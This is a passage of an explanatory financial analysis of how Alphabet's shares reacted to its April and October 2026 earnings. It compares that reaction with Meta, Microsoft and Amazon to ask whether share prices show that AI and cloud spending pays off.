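| Close on 30 April | 10.0% |

The first figure comes from after-hours trading, when fewer people trade and prices can swing widely. Liedtke (2026), in *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings*, put the rise at more than 6%, and Gerut put it at almost 7%. The next two intraday figures come from Vanguard's *Meta shares plummet near 10% after earnings, Google skyrockets* (2026) and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). The 9.1% figure comes from the San Mateo Daily Journal. Briefing.com reported that Alphabet's Class C shares closed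 at $381.94, up $34.63.

Amazon's shares show how unreliable early price moves can be. They fell nearly 2% after hours and then rose about 3% (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon’s cloud sales are growing the most in 15 quarters*). They opened down 2% the next day but closed up 0.8%. Microsoft's shares closed down 3.9% and Meta's down 8.55%.

Alphabet's shares gained 34% in April, but they were already up about 22% before the results. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 10.4% in the same month as the market recovered from losses linked to the war with Iran. The monthly gain is therefore weak evidence of how investors judged the quarter.

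### What a one-day reaction measures

A share's price depends on the profits investors expect from the company and on how much they discount later profits. Because the price already reflects those expectations, the company's results move it only if they change what investors expect.

Suppose the invented cloud company owns one new $600 server. Investors value the server by adding up the cash it will bring in over six years, discounted at 8% a year, so that $108 due in a year is worth $100 today. Running costs are still $90 a year. The company then reports a different rent from the one investors expected.

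| Rent expected | Rent reported | Value before | Value after | Change | Worth its $600 cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $210 | $509 | $555 | +9% | No |
| $300 | $270 | $971 | $832 | −14% | Yes |

The shares can rise even if the investment doesn't cover its cost of capital, and they can fall even if the investment is excellent.

Alphabet had about 12.1 billion shares in April, so the $34.63 rise in its share price added roughly $420 billion to its value. At a discount rate of 8%, an extra $34 billion of profit every year forever would be worth about that much. Google Cloud's profit beat the consensus forecast by $1.6 billion, which would come to $6.4 billion a year before tax if repeated every quarter. Most of the rise must therefore have come from higher expectations for later years or from other parts of the results.

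#### Subtracting the market's own move

Some of a share's movement on any day has nothing to do with the company's results. The simplest correction is to subtract the percentage change in a broad index from the share's, which gives the market-adjusted return. On 30 April the S&P 500 rose 1.02% to 7,209.01.

| 30 April 2026 | Change at the close | Market-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +9.97% | +8.95% |
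| Amazon | +0.77% | −0.25% |
| Microsoft | −3.93% | −4.95% |
| Meta | −8.55% | −9.57% |

This correction is slightly too large for Alphabet, because Alphabet is in the index and helped to lift it. If Alphabet made up 6% of the index, the other companies rose only about 0.45% on average, and Alphabet beat them by about 9.5 percentage points. On either calculation, the general market explains little of Alphabet's rise.

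### Whether investors reward cloud revenue

Many commentators concluded that investors reward spending on AI when they can see cloud customers paying for it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta, Microsoft, or Alphabet* (2026) drew the lesson that "visible ROI gets rewarded". Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com quoted by Liedtke, said Alphabet was "no longer asking investors to underwrite AI spending on faith". The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee made the same point in *Meta Needs to Stop Spending as If It's a Cloud Giant* (2026), observing that Meta was spending on the scale of the cloud companies without being one.

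Microsoft doesn't fit this view well. It had a large, fast-growing cloud business and had just published a dollar figure for its AI revenue, but its shares fell after it raised its spending forecast. Amazon also had paying cloud customers, and AWS revenue beat expectations, but its shares roughly matched the market. Of the three companies with large cloud businesses, only Alphabet clearly beat the index.

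Investors may have wanted to see cloud growth well above their expectations, which would explain all three reactions. This is a narrower claim that concerns surprises more than returns. Investors may also have expected Alphabet to take business from its rivals, as Melissa Otto suggested to Gerut. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% the same day, and Briefing.com reported that some analysts attributed the fall to growing competition from companies such as Alphabet and Amazon. Taking business from rivals can be very good for Alphabet's shareholders without making AI investment profitable for the industry as a whole.

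The view that AI spending pays off got more support from share prices in July, when Microsoft had what the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 7/30/2026* (2026) called a "monster day" after signs that its AI spending was producing profits. But one analyst quoted in Semafor's *Investors grapple with Big Tech’s AI spending spree* (2026) said of the April results, "We didn't learn anything", because it was still unclear whether the spending would lead to margins like those of software companies.

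### Alphabet and Meta on the same evening

Alphabet and Meta offer a better test than most pairs of companies. Both earn most of their revenue from advertising, and both raised their capex forecasts on the evening of 29 April, but only Alphabet could point to cloud customers.

| First quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 22% | 33% |
| Growth in operating income | 30% | 30% |
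| Operating margin | 36% | 41% |
| Capex as a share of revenue | 32% | 35% |
| Free cash flow, $ billion (a year earlier) | 10.1 (19.0) | 12.4 (10.3) |
| Increase in 2026 capex forecast, $ billion | 5 | 10 |
| Market-adjusted return on 30 April | +8.95% | −9.57% |

Meta was at least as good an investment as Alphabet on that quarter's results alone. Meta (2026) reported faster revenue growth and a higher margin, and its free cash flow rose while Alphabet's nearly halved. The difference in share prices must have come from what investors expected next. That fits the common reading, since a company with a cloud business can sell spare computing capacity to outsiders, whereas Meta has to earn its money back through its own products. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan downgraded Meta's shares on 30 April and argued that it had "a more challenging path to returns" beyond advertising, according to *Meta stock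 slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results*.

Several other differences could have produced the same result, however.

Google Cloud's revenue beat forecasts by about 10%, while Meta's revenue beat them by just over 1%. Meta's operating income, however, was $22.9 billion, 18% above the $19.4 billion that analysts expected, according to Newsquawk's *Meta Platforms (META) Q1 2026 (USD)*. Earnings per share are a poor guide for either company, because $2.35 of Alphabet's $5.11 came from gains on its shareholdings and $3.13 of Meta's $10.44 came from a tax benefit.

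Search also contributed to the rise in Alphabet's shares. Its revenue had grown 19%, and it still earned most of Alphabet's profit. Investors had worried for years that chatbots would damage that business. If that fear eased in April, the shares could have risen strongly even with an ordinary quarter at Google Cloud.

Meta gave investors other reasons to sell. It forecast second-quarter revenue of $58 billion to $61 billion, and the middle of that range was almost exactly what analysts expected. It warned that trials over young people's use of its services might cause a material loss. It also raised its capex forecast by twice as much as Alphabet did, mainly because components had become more expensive, so much of the extra money would buy no extra computing. Alphabet's increase came from its purchase of Intersect.

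Anmuth's downgrade may have added to the fall, but it isn't a fully separate cause, because it rested partly on the same doubt about returns. Momentum doesn't easily explain the difference either. Alphabet's shares had risen 26% in the six months before the results while Meta's had fallen nearly 11%, according to RTHK's *Alphabet soars as Meta stumbles over AI costs* (2026), so investors already expected more of Alphabet.

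Nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two share price reactions came from cloud revenue, because there are only two companies to compare and they differ in many other ways.

### The fall in October

Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% to $289.95 in after-hours trading on 28 October, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled, which suggests that investors don't simply reward cloud growth.

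The next day the Class A shares closed at $283.82, down 12.64%. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Big Alphabet Miss* called it their worst day ever. The S&P 500 lost 0.3%, so the market-adjusted return was about −12.3%. Estimates of the lost market value again changed during the day. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) cites $511 billion at 9:35 a.m. and $480 billion at 1:30 p.m.

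Analysts disagreed about the cause. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush thought the slowdown in Search outweighed everything else, though he still recommended the shares. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors praised Google Cloud and said "the problem is everything else", above all the fear that AI was eating into Search. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas pointed to competition from ChatGPT and Meta's Muse agent. If such agents shop for people, fewer people will see Google's ads.

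Other analysts looked at the cost. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter running, and Ryan Lee of the fund company Direxion said this was harder to justify without growth elsewhere to offset it. Luke Lango, the analyst who complained that Alphabet was spending shareholders' money, saw "a 'how do we pay for it' problem" but no lack of demand.

Lango also dismissed the $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's shareholdings as "accounting noise". He was right, but the loss explains only part of the earnings shortfall. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share, when analysts expected about $3.00. Adding back the 55 cents lost on shareholdings gives $2.67, still 11% below their forecast.

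Even Google Cloud may have disappointed some investors. Its revenue of $30.7 billion beat the published forecast of $28.8 billion by $1.9 billion. But MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) cites Mark Shmulik of Bernstein as saying that institutional investors had been hoping for growth of more than 115%. That would have required revenue of about $32.6 billion, about $1.9 billion more than Google Cloud reported.

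These explanations have different implications for the return on AI. A slowdown in Search caused by exchange rates or weaker retailers would be unrelated to it. If AI Mode is replacing searches that earn more, the lost advertising revenue is a cost of AI that reduces the return. Cash flow worries relate to how Alphabet pays for its data centres until they earn the money back. The 12.6% fall combines all of these, and the price alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

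Analyst Dan Ives, who had also been enthusiastic in April, thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. Gerut reports that Ives called the results "the Cloud print we have been waiting for" and said they mattered more than Search.

### What happened to the April gain

Alphabet's shares had lost all of the April gain before the October results came out. Class C shares were at about $347 just before the April results. Class A shares, which trade at nearly the same price, were at about $325 just before the October results. After the October fall, Alphabet's shares were roughly 26% below their 30 April close, while the S&P 500 had risen 7% over the same period. Anyone who took the April rise as proof that AI spending pays off would have to take the later fall as proof that it doesn't, even though Google Cloud's revenue and margin had both improved.

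Some of the causes lay outside Alphabet. Kiplinger reported that in late October traders put the chance of a December interest-rate rise at 78%. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which are especially important to a company spending heavily on data centres. AI shares were still falling on 19 November because investors worried that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

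Share prices contain some information because investors risk their own or their clients' money, and many of them study the industry closely. The two reactions are good evidence that investors became more hopeful about Alphabet's future profits in April and less hopeful in October. But they were responding largely to published revenue, profit and cash figures, so the April rise shouldn't count as additional evidence. Investors also lacked the figures that Alphabet does not publish.

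Alphabet now sells new shares to help pay for its plans, so the share price can affect the return as well as reflect it. Raising $10 billion takes about 26 million shares at the 30 April closing price and about 35 million at the 29 October close. At the lower October price, existing shareholders give up more of the company's future profits to build the same data centres.
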